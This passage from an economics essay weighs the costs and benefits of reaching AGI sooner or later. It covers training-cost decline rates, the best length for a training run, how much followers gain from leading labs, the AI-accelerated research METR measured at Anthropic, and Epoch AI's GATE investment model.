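This matches the usual estimate for training, but probably by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation might make AGI cheap to run soon after it arrives, but it can't make the first AGI cheap to build, because there would be no AGI to imitate yet.

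### What a year of waiting saves

The table applies a range of these rates to the $100 billion run.

| Basis for the rates | Algorithms, per year | Hardware, per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm only | 1.3× | 1.3× | $59 billion | $35 billion |
| GPT-2 to nanochat | 2.5× with hardware | – | $40 billion | $16 billion |
| The usual estimates | 3× | 1.3× | $26 billion | $6.6 billion |
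| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 1.5× | $11 billion | $1.2 billion |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16× | 1.5× | $4.2 billion | $170 million |

At MIRI's upper figure of sixtyfold, the run would cost about $12 million after two years, which is hard to believe for a capability that nobody has reached before.

At the usual rates, each month of waiting cuts the cost by about 11%. The rule for the best date implies that a developer should stop waiting when the month's saving falls below what the month is worth. If AGI is worth $10 billion a month, as in the earlier example, that point comes when the run costs about $93 billion. The slowest rates in the table raise this threshold to about $230 billion, and the fastest lower it to $43 billion. This is only about a fivefold difference, although the costs after two years differ by a factor of 200. The threshold is also proportional to the value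 of AGI, so a developer that is unsure how long to wait may learn more from a better estimate of that value than of algorithmic progress.

### When starting later finishes sooner

Waiting can even save time. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, who worked at the University of Arizona's observatory, showed this in a half-joking paper called *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation takes N months on a machine bought today, someone who waits s months before buying will finish after

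s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

The best wait is the value of s that minimizes this total. If a calculation started now would take less than 18 ÷ ln 2 months, or about 26, it is best to start immediately. If it would take longer, it is best to wait 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months, after which the calculation takes 26 months whatever the value of N. A 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if it starts after a year than if it starts now. A 100-month calculation is best started after 35 months and finishes 61 months from now.

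Faster progress shortens the critical time. If methods and chips together improve 3.9-fold a year, the critical time is about nine months. A developer whose budget would pay for a two-year run today would finish about six months sooner by waiting nine months and then training for nine.

This is a reason to start a training run later, but not to prefer a later AGI. It also depends on the developer having a fixed budget and buying all its chips at once. A developer with more money could shorten the run by buying more chips now.

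### The longest useful training run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, fixed the deadline instead and asked when a developer should start. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline D gets an amount of computation per dollar proportional to

e^(gS) × (D − S)

Starting slightly later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. The chips improve at a proportional rate of g, while the time left shrinks at a proportional rate of 1 ÷ (D − S). The gain and loss balance when the run lasts 1/g. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 1/g is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months, which is the figure in the 1999 paper.

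Sevilla and colleagues used a g of 0.281 for chips alone, which gives a best training run length of about 3.6 years. A developer that starts early also commits itself to older methods, so Sevilla and colleagues added 0.541 for algorithms, based on a 44-fold gain over seven years in computer vision. That raised g to 0.822 and cut the best length to 1.22 years, which is their headline figure of 14 to 15 months.

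Epoch AI later cut this to about nine months. It kept the formula but replaced the rate from computer vision, about 1.7-fold a year, with threefold, and used 1.35-fold for hardware. This makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so 1/g is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Growing budgets are another reason to start late, but they matter less if a developer can add new chips during the run. With the 2022 figures, the best run length is 6.5 months for a developer that can't add chips and 10.2 months for one that can.

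Developers don't seem to choose the length of their runs this way. Among 95 training runs up to about 2023 with usable records, the longest lasted six months, within the nine-month limit. But the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar than shorter ones, so many developers could have gained by training longer.

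The model doesn't account for the gaps between chip releases. New chips appear only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no better hardware. The model also counts the chips' whole price against one run, although a developer can keep using them afterward. Missing the best run length has a fairly small effect. By the model's formula, a run half as long as the best one gets 82% of the maximum effective computation, and a run twice as long gets 74%.

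Nine months may still be a reasonable upper limit for a training run, because developers also keep runs short to release models before their rivals do. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once developers can no longer gain by lengthening their runs, they will have to buy chips faster or accept slower growth in computation.

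### Cheaper old models, dearer new ones

Although any given capability gets cheaper, leading models are getting more expensive to train. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. This cost includes energy and the depreciation of the hardware during the run, rather than its full purchase price (Epoch AI, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*).

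More recent estimates differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and training computation fivefold, which is consistent if a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the record cost of a training run, and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or only about twofold a year. Developers publish little about their training costs, so all these rates are uncertain.

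Using the best models is getting more expensive too. *The Price of Progress* puts the rise at 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computation, the better answer costs ten times as much.

Both trends bring AGI closer, because developers can afford it once their budgets reach its cost. Suppose again that the final run would cost $100 billion today, and that a developer can spend at most $500 million on one run. If its budget grows 2.4-fold a year and the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, the developer can afford the run after 2.4 years, at about $4 billion. If the budget stays at $500 million, the developer can afford it after 3.9 years. The growing budget brings the run forward by a year and a half and adds $3.5 billion to its cost. This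 assumes that the cost would fall just as fast without the extra spending, which is doubtful.

### An unknown requirement

All these rates come from capabilities that developers had already reached. Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, so the $100 billion in these examples is a guess.

A wrong guess about how much computation AGI needs affects the cost much more than the date. At the usual rates, if AGI needs a hundred times more computation than a developer thought, a fixed budget will cover it about 3.4 years later than planned. At the slowest rates in the table, the delay is almost nine years. Waiting a year saves 74% of the cost whatever the requirement is, which is $74 billion on a $100 billion run and $7.4 trillion on one a hundred times larger.

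Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* handles this uncertainty with a wide range of possible requirements. It also lets users adjust its rate of algorithmic progress, which is based on computer vision, in case methods for transformative AI improve at a different pace. This reflects the uncertainty more honestly than a single number would, but users still have to choose the adjustment, and they can't determine it from data on past models.

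A more serious possibility is that today's methods could not produce AGI with any amount of computation. Perhaps no network of the present kind can form lasting memories, however large it is. The formula would then have no starting value for F, and the cost would be infinite until somebody found the missing method, when it would suddenly become finite. A steady yearly rate would predict such a discovery poorly, though researchers can sometimes estimate afterwards how much extra computation would have had the same effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation for the main stage of training.

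The fastest measured falls in cost are the least relevant to a first AGI. MIRI's figures and the 31-fold fall in the price of high test scores both describe what happened after somebody had shown that a capability was possible and given others a model to imitate. For a first AGI, a fall of 2.5- to 4-fold a year seems more plausible. The fall could be slower if no new method matches the transformer. It could also be faster, because a training run for AGI would probably be larger than any before it, and some methods that do little for small models may save a great deal at that scale. But developers would have to pay for very large runs to find out which methods those are.

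## Whether costs would still fall if developers waited

A developer that waits for cheaper training relies on others to find better methods and design better chips, and AI developers fund much of that work. Some of the fall in cost would happen even if AI developers waited, because universities publish research and buyers of phones and game consoles also pay for better chips. The rest is induced progress, which happens only because AI developers spend money on research and production.

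The two parts multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln(yearly fall in cost) = ln(fall that arrives regardless) + ln(induced fall)

Suppose the cost of reaching AGI falls sixfold a year, and the field's spending causes half of that fall on a logarithmic scale. If the whole field stopped spending, the cost would fall by a factor of only about 2.4 a year, the square root of six. After two years, a $100 billion training run would cost about $17 billion, compared with $2.8 billion if spending had continued.

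The induced share depends on who is waiting. For example, ten equal developers might together produce the whole sixfold fall and share everything they learn. If one of them stops, nine tenths of the logarithmic gain remains and the cost still falls about fivefold a year. If all ten stop, the cost doesn't fall at all. One developer can therefore save a lot by waiting, but all ten can't do so at once. If the developers were duplicating each other's work, losing one would slow the fall even less.

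### Stopping and standing still

A field could also keep spending without increasing its budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a way to model this case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, how fast algorithmic efficiency improves depends on how efficient algorithms already are and on research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI assistance. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The return to research is the ratio of these two growth rates, measured in logarithms, so it is about one.

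In the simplest case with that ratio, a given amount of effort always adds the same absolute amount to efficiency. If efficiency is 1 today, it grows as follows.

| Research effort | Efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Stays at today's level | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If research effort stayed constant, better methods would halve the cost of a training run in the first year but cut it by only about a quarter in the third. The return to research is uncertain, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite some estimates of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, which would roughly double the return, so holding effort constant would slow progress less.

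Progress in methods may also depend on developers continuing to buy more computing. As Gundlach and colleagues found, some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computation used in training. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until T grows as well. A field that froze its computing could then keep making discoveries without getting any benefit from them. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs only because large runs were what developers were planning. If computing stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed size.

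### What followers gain from a leader

The best evidence on how much a developer can save by following others comes from China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) had earlier estimated three to six months. Chinese developers publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so seven months is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. At the usual rates of progress, waiting seven months more than halves the cost of a given training run.

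ChinaTalk's late-2026 analysis estimates how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could not follow American work. It starts with an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation from the leaders' models recovers about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind.

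Distillation is only one way for a developer to follow a leader. The developer can also read published research and adopt methods that the leader has shown to work, without paying for the failed experiments. It can buy training data and practice tasks some months after the leader did, when sellers charge much less. Employees talk to people at other firms, and spies may steal unpublished information.

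The leaders evidently think this knowledge is valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that publishing this evidence risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also said that it was commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive for secrecy.

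A rough check supports 13 to 14 months as a starting point. If training computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer needs about 12 months to make up a 16-fold disadvantage. But this calculation treats both sides' methods as equally good. A developer cut off from American work would have to find the methods itself, with fewer chips for experiments. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers use computing more efficiently, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* found no strong evidence for it in 2025. Without American work to follow, the lag could therefore be longer than 14 months.

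The contribution of distillation is less certain. IFP based its figure on little evidence, including experiments with R1, a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. ChinaTalk suspects that following as a whole is worth somewhat more than six and a half months, because distillation is only one of many channels.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months, so these dates can also understate the lag. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, said in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may even be widening for this reason. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lag, but the headline figures seem to leave them out. Including them makes the present lag about nine months. If the American lead in computing is worth only 13 months, following American developers then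 saves Chinese developers only four months. If following saves six and a half months, Chinese developers would be more than 15 months behind on their own.

So following is probably worth between four months and a year. That could change, because Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them.

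So leaders cause part of their followers' progress. ChinaTalk reasons that if American developers held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. A follower can reduce its own cost of developing AGI by waiting, but only if another developer builds it first.

### Whether each step costs more

The history of computer chips suggests that improvements get more expensive as a field advances, so a constant budget would not sustain the same rate of progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that chips improved by a steady 35% a year for decades, while the effective number of researchers working on them rose nearly 20-fold after 1971 (summarised in New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*). Corn and soybean yields follow a similar pattern. Cotton and wheat are partial exceptions, because constant research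 effort kept their yields growing at a constant rate for long periods.

AI research seems to resemble chip research more than wheat research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion, an economics newsletter. They also estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

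Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest the same. If effort and efficiency both triple each year, each threefold gain in efficiency takes a year and three times as much effort as the one before. The cost grows more slowly than the effort because computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls 1.3-fold a year, for example, three times as much computing costs only 2.3 times as much a year later.

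A developer that waits a year and finds its final training run two thirds cheaper benefits from a year of research that cost more than any previous year's. If others paid for that research, the developer keeps the whole saving, but the net saving for the field as a whole is smaller by the cost of the research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now do some of this research, and they could make each step cheaper again. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80%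 of the acceleration.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

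METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, mentions other explanations, including a one-time jump and training that improves test scores more than underlying abilities. Benjamin Todd had suggested in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that one of Anthropic's models might have advanced because of an unusually large increase in training computation. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic withheld so much of the evidence.

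It seems likely that part of the measured acceleration in capability is specific to the tests and would not make AGI cheaper. Suppose that computation previously grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and that capability depends on the logarithm of their product. If capability now rises 1.9 times as fast while computation grows at the same rate as before, efficiency has to improve about 34-fold a year, more than three times the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If capability rises only 1.4 times as fast, efficiency has to improve about ninefold a year.

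Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI research has diminishing returns at every stage. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, that is, to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues put it much closer to that point. In their calculation, the loop sustains itself when

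return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

where 6.5 is the number of points that a unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency adds. With a return of one, each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they took Anthropic engineers' report that AI made them four times as productive and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point.

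That is probably too high as an average for the period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. But the figure seems to be rising. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. By October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred a more than twofold gain from coding assistants alone, based on the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, and some of his colleagues disagreed even with that.

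Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold call their calibration very loose in a note for METR (2026), and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who covers AI, arguing that such an acceleration is likely. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on problems whose answers are easy to check.

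The sceptics and METR disagree less than they seem to. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and that it can become self-reinforcing before anyone notices an acceleration. Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast even if Naam is right about the loop. METR also measured progress per year, while Garicano and Imas looked at progress per dollar. A company that uses far more computing to run AI research assistants can progress faster while paying more for each step. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

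### What AI assistance does to the cost of hurrying

Hiring and training good researchers takes months, but a developer with enough chips can start a thousand copies of an AI system in an afternoon, and the copies can work day and night. This reduces one of the main costs of moving quickly, because the developer can try many approaches at once without finding a person to work on each.

The experiments still need chips, though. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would be maybe five times faster with ten times the computing. On that guess, work that takes five months with today's chips would take one month with ten times as many. The developer would pay for ten chip-months instead of five for every chip it has now, so its computing bill would double. By the same relationship,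 halving the time would raise the bill by about 35%.

AI assistants reduce this penalty if they can replace some experiments with better reasoning about which ones to run. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, the assistants only lengthen the queue for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental computing, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra copies of an AI system help to solve many problems quickly but add little on the hardest ones. If he is right, AI assistance should make it cheaper to hurry routine engineering than a conceptual breakthrough.

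Faster AI-assisted research also increases what one developer can save by waiting, as long as its rivals keep working and their discoveries spread. For the field as a whole, it makes more of the progress depend on continued spending, because the assistants improve only if developers keep training new ones, and they do research only while somebody pays to run them.

### One curve for hurrying and waiting

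A single formula can combine the costs of hurrying with the savings from waiting. If AGI arrives T years from now, the cost up to then is

F ÷ xᵀ + H ÷ T + k × T

The first term is the cost of the final training run, which is F today and falls by a factor of x each year. The second is the extra cost of parallel research and rushed construction, which shrinks as the schedule lengthens. The third is annual spending until AGI arrives, such as salaries and routine experiments.

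Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final run would cost $100 billion today and that this cost would fall by a factor of 3.9 each year. One developer has a haste cost of $60 billion divided by the number of years it takes, and spends another $5 billion a year. Its rivals together spend $50 billion a year whatever it does.

| Arrival | Final run | The developer's whole programme | The whole field |
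|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $26 billion | $91 billion | $141 billion |
| After 1½ years | $13 billion | $61 billion | $136 billion |
| After 2 years | $6.6 billion | $47 billion | $147 billion |
| After 3 years | $1.7 billion | $37 billion | $187 billion |
| After 4 years | $0.4 billion | $35 billion | $235 billion |
| After 6 years | Under $0.1 billion | $40 billion | $340 billion |

The developer's programme is cheapest if AGI arrives in just under four years. The field's total cost is lowest if it arrives in about 16 months, because rivals spend another $50 billion each year. If AI assistants halved the cost of haste, the developer's cheapest date would be just over three years from now.

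These figures assume that the rivals keep working. Suppose instead that the whole field stops for two years and then makes the same 18-month push. If half of the fall in cost, measured in logarithms, is induced, the cost of the final run drops by a factor of 3.9 during the pause, from $13 billion to $3.3 billion. The field then saves about $10 billion out of $136 billion, but it saves nothing if all of the fall is induced.

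An earlier date therefore makes the final training run more expensive in almost every case, except when the alternative is a field-wide halt during which nothing would get cheaper. It usually makes a single developer's programme more expensive too, at least if that developer is already hurrying and can learn from its rivals. For the whole field, an earlier date can cost less if the alternative is several more years of every developer searching for a way to build AGI, but it costs more if developers would otherwise spend much less in the meantime. Part of the field's saving arises only because spending after AGI arrives isn't counted, although the companies would probably go on spending.

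## What an earlier date is worth in money

In the example that combined the two kinds of cost, a developer aiming for AGI after one year rather than two paid $44 billion more. Whether the earlier date is worth that depends on how much money the extra year with AGI brings in. People who agree about everything AGI will do can still disagree about this amount, because they may expect different things to happen afterwards.

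### One better year or many

Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 instead of 2033. This might bring all later growth forward by a year, so that the world is as rich in 2040 as it would otherwise have been in 2041. Or it might raise output only in 2032, so that from 2033 onwards the world is no richer than it would have been anyway.

Let v(s) be the yearly benefit s years after arrival, r the discount rate and Δ the number of years gained. Measured at the earlier arrival date, the speed-up is worth

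if the whole path moves forward: (1 − e^(−rΔ)) × ∫ v(s)·e^(−rs) ds, taken from 0 to ∞

if the later path catches up: ∫ v(s)·e^(−rs) ds, taken from 0 to Δ

A hypothetical benefit from AGI starts at $1 trillion in the first year after arrival, rises by $1 trillion a year until it reaches $20 trillion, and then stays at that level.

| Benefit in trillions of dollars | AGI in 2033 | AGI in 2032, path moves forward | AGI in 2032, later path catches up |
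|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2033 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2042 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 2052 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Present value of the gain, at 3% | – | 15.3 | 1.0 |

If the whole stream of benefits arrives a year earlier, the world gains $1 trillion a year for 20 years. At a 3% discount rate, that gain has a present value of $15.3 trillion, which is about 3% of the value of the whole stream, because a one-year delay reduces the stream's value by about 3%. If the later path catches up after the first year, the gain is only that year's $1 trillion.

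The difference comes entirely from growth in the benefit, so the two formulas give the same answer when the benefit is constant, like the $10 billion a month in the first section. If the benefit grows forever at a rate g below the discount rate r, a short speed-up is worth r ÷ (r − g) times as much when the path moves earlier. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 3%, that is three times as much. If the benefit grows faster than the discount rate forever, the present value is infinite and the formula can't be used. Economists who model very fast growth therefore usually discount people's wellbeing instead of dollars.

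Which case is more realistic depends on what limits growth after AGI arrives. If hospitals and firms need 20 years to reorganise and can't start until they have the technology, an earlier arrival brings the whole growth path forward. If the limit is the number of robots and power stations, and these will be ready on the same date either way, an economy that gets AGI later catches up. A later AGI would also arrive in a world with more chips, so it could spread faster. Both cases probably apply in part.

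The developer would need to collect 0.3% of the world's gain in the first case, and 4.4% in the second, to recover the extra $44 billion that the speed-up costs.

### The argument from wages

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) argues that the value of AGI could justify far more investment than anyone is making. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that sum, so enormous spending would be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward. The paper cites an example calculation in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Sevilla et al., 2024), a report on whether training computation could keep growing about fourfold a year.

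If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and a later arrival would eventually lead to the same output, each day gained is worth about $137 billion. Spending $25 trillion to speed up automation would then break even if it saved six months. If automation would otherwise come in 20 years, discounting at 5% raises the break-even point to about 16 months.

But the average is the wrong test, because the rule for the best date requires the last trillion to pay for itself too. To do that, it must save about a week without discounting, or 19 days with it. A large total value is little evidence of how much time the last trillion would save, and that trillion might save none if chipmaking machines take more than a year to arrive.

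The wage bill is also a poor measure of what the world would gain. If AI did exactly the work people do now, the world would produce the same goods. The $50 trillion would go to the owners of AI instead of to workers, who would lose their pay but gain free time. The world gains only if AI lets it produce more, or if people value the time they get back. The owners might not collect the full amount, because competition between AI companies would push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of running it. But developers could run far more AI workers than there are people, so the gain in output could eventually be much larger than today's wages.

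### How GATE works

The $25 trillion comes from GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), Epoch AI's model of AI investment. *GATE* (2025) describes the model's calculation, which runs in a loop. The calculation assumes that a planner controls the world economy and tries to give a typical household the best possible stream of consumption, with later consumption discounted.

**Investment.** Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. Adding twice as many chips in a year costs more than twice as much.

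**Effective computation** is the number of operations the chips perform, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms increase the effective computation of every installed chip, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. Chips lose about 30% of their value a year. The planner uses some of the computation to train AI systems and the rest to run them.

**Automation.** The share of the economy's tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the computation used in training:

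share = s + (1 − s) × log(C ÷ A) ÷ log(B ÷ A)

Here s is the share of tasks that AI can already do, C is the effective computation used in training, A is the value of C at which further automation begins, and B is the value at which AI can do every task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 10%, A is 10²⁸ operations and B is 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase in C then automates another 11% of tasks, and a training run of 10³² operations brings the total to 55%. Using more computation to run a system can partly replace training. A hundredfold increase in that computation has the same effect as making the training run 10 to 100 times larger.

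In GATE's model of output, AI systems are "digital workers" that do the tasks they can, and people do the others. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest, as when a factory has plenty of designers but too few electricians. With GATE's formula and default setting, unlimited free AI labour on half of all tasks would multiply the economy's effective labour by only 5.8 if everyone moved to the other half, and by 2.9 if nobody could change jobs. At 90% of tasks, the figures are 345 and 35.

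**Reinvestment.** Higher output gives the planner more to invest, and the loop begins again.

These numbers help explain why GATE produces rapid growth well before full automation. Unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks multiplies effective labour by about 2.5, which over five years is growth of 20% a year. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that growth in the model could exceed 20% at this level of automation. Growth above 30% generally required AI that could do 50% to 70% of tasks.

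### The $25 trillion result

With default settings, GATE's planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. For comparison, Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres, had commitments of $500 billion. The planner's investment is this large before AI produces much of value because it is calculated to take account of the eventual gains from full automation.

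Potlogea and Ho tried two changes that might make the planner more cautious. First, they had the planner treat research spending as a tenth of its true amount, to imitate firms that profit from only part of what their research achieves. This barely changed investment in 2025. They then added a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. With both changes, investment fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

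Neither change tests the result very hard. The first affects only the returns to research, and the planner still counts everything that AI adds to the world's consumption. A company that expected to keep a tenth of that benefit would behave quite differently. In the second, the disappointing outcome is still 30% automation, at which point growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a comparison of published estimates, reports a much lower forecast from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years and to add 0.07 percentage points to yearly growth. It gives a growth figure of 18 points for Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model of AGI, about 250 times as much.

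Epoch AI doesn't present these results as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, as the default settings predict, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found it just as hard to believe. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter summary of the model, reports that the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion, to AI, and calls this result unrealistic. One reason it gives is that the model lets software replace people in every task, although much of the work would need robots.

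The model also has technical problems. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* mentions that it has more than forty parameters and a clunky solution method. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that this method can fail to find the best plan, and advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check whether it still holds.

Outside reviewers disagreed about which way GATE errs. Epoch AI published a review by an economist who admired the model but objected that it assumes the relationship between people and AI never changes, when AI that makes experienced staff more productive today might supervise or replace them later. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the model far too conservative because it effectively ignores AI that works much faster or better than people. He found even its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the one he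 considered most likely.

The economist's review also raised a problem that matters more for the choice of date, which is that AI companies ignore some of the dangers of their research, including political instability and loss of control over weapons, as well as some of its benefits. So it isn't obvious that they invest too little, and slowing down might be good for society. *On Not Feeling the AGI* similarly points out that GATE leaves out regulation and the chance that everyone dies. Without a risk of catastrophe, the model's planner has no reason to delay except cost, so GATE can't show that a faster schedule is better when that risk is included.

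### Who would receive the gains

The world could gain a lot while most people gain little. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth but reduce workers' share of income. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by about 85% once automation passes a critical point.

How the gains from AGI are shared matters because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose ten people each have an income of 10, and that doubling anyone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If AGI doubles their total income to 200, but nine of them lose 85% of their income and the tenth, who owns the AI, receives the rest, total wellbeing falls sharply. It would fall even if AGI multiplied total income a hundredfold, as long as the nine still lost 85% of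 theirs. If the ten shared the doubled income equally, everyone would be better off. The value of an earlier arrival therefore depends partly on whether governments will have found a way to spread the gains by then, and a later date might give them time to do so.

### What investors seem to believe

If GATE were roughly right, investors could make a fortune by spending much more on AI. Potlogea and Ho are not sure why they don't. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, dislike uncertain odds, or assume that life will go on as usual. The model may also be wrong about something that investors understand.

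Interest rates offer a rough test of what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the standard theory, the interest rate after inflation is

impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1% a year and θ at 1.5, ordinary growth of 2% implies a rate of 4%. Growth of 23% implies more than 35%. Even a 10% chance of 30% growth in the coming year, with 2% growth otherwise, would raise the one-year rate to about 7.5%.

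Expecting a disaster should also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future that may not come. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points. The governments of large, stable countries pay far less than this after inflation, which suggests that most people who lend to them expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon. But the theory is crude. Real rates in rich countries have often been below the 4% it predicts for ordinary growth, and lenders who expect AGI to enrich only a few owners may see no reason to save less.

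Capital spending suggests more optimism, but far less than GATE's planner has. The $720–740 billion that the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026 is about 3% of the planner's $25 trillion. If everything they bought wore out at 30% a year, as chips do in GATE, and they wanted a 10% return, the investment would have to earn about $290 billion in its first year, after running costs. That is 0.6% of the world's wage bill. The companies could therefore justify their spending without believing that AGI is near, if they expected AI to take over a small part of existing work or expected to sell profitable new services.

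Neither kind of evidence shows that investors are right. They may not have thought enough about AGI, and the companies building it probably know more about its progress than the average bondholder does. But anyone who defends GATE's $25 trillion figure has to explain why almost nobody with money at stake acts as if it were correct.

### How much risk faster growth can justify

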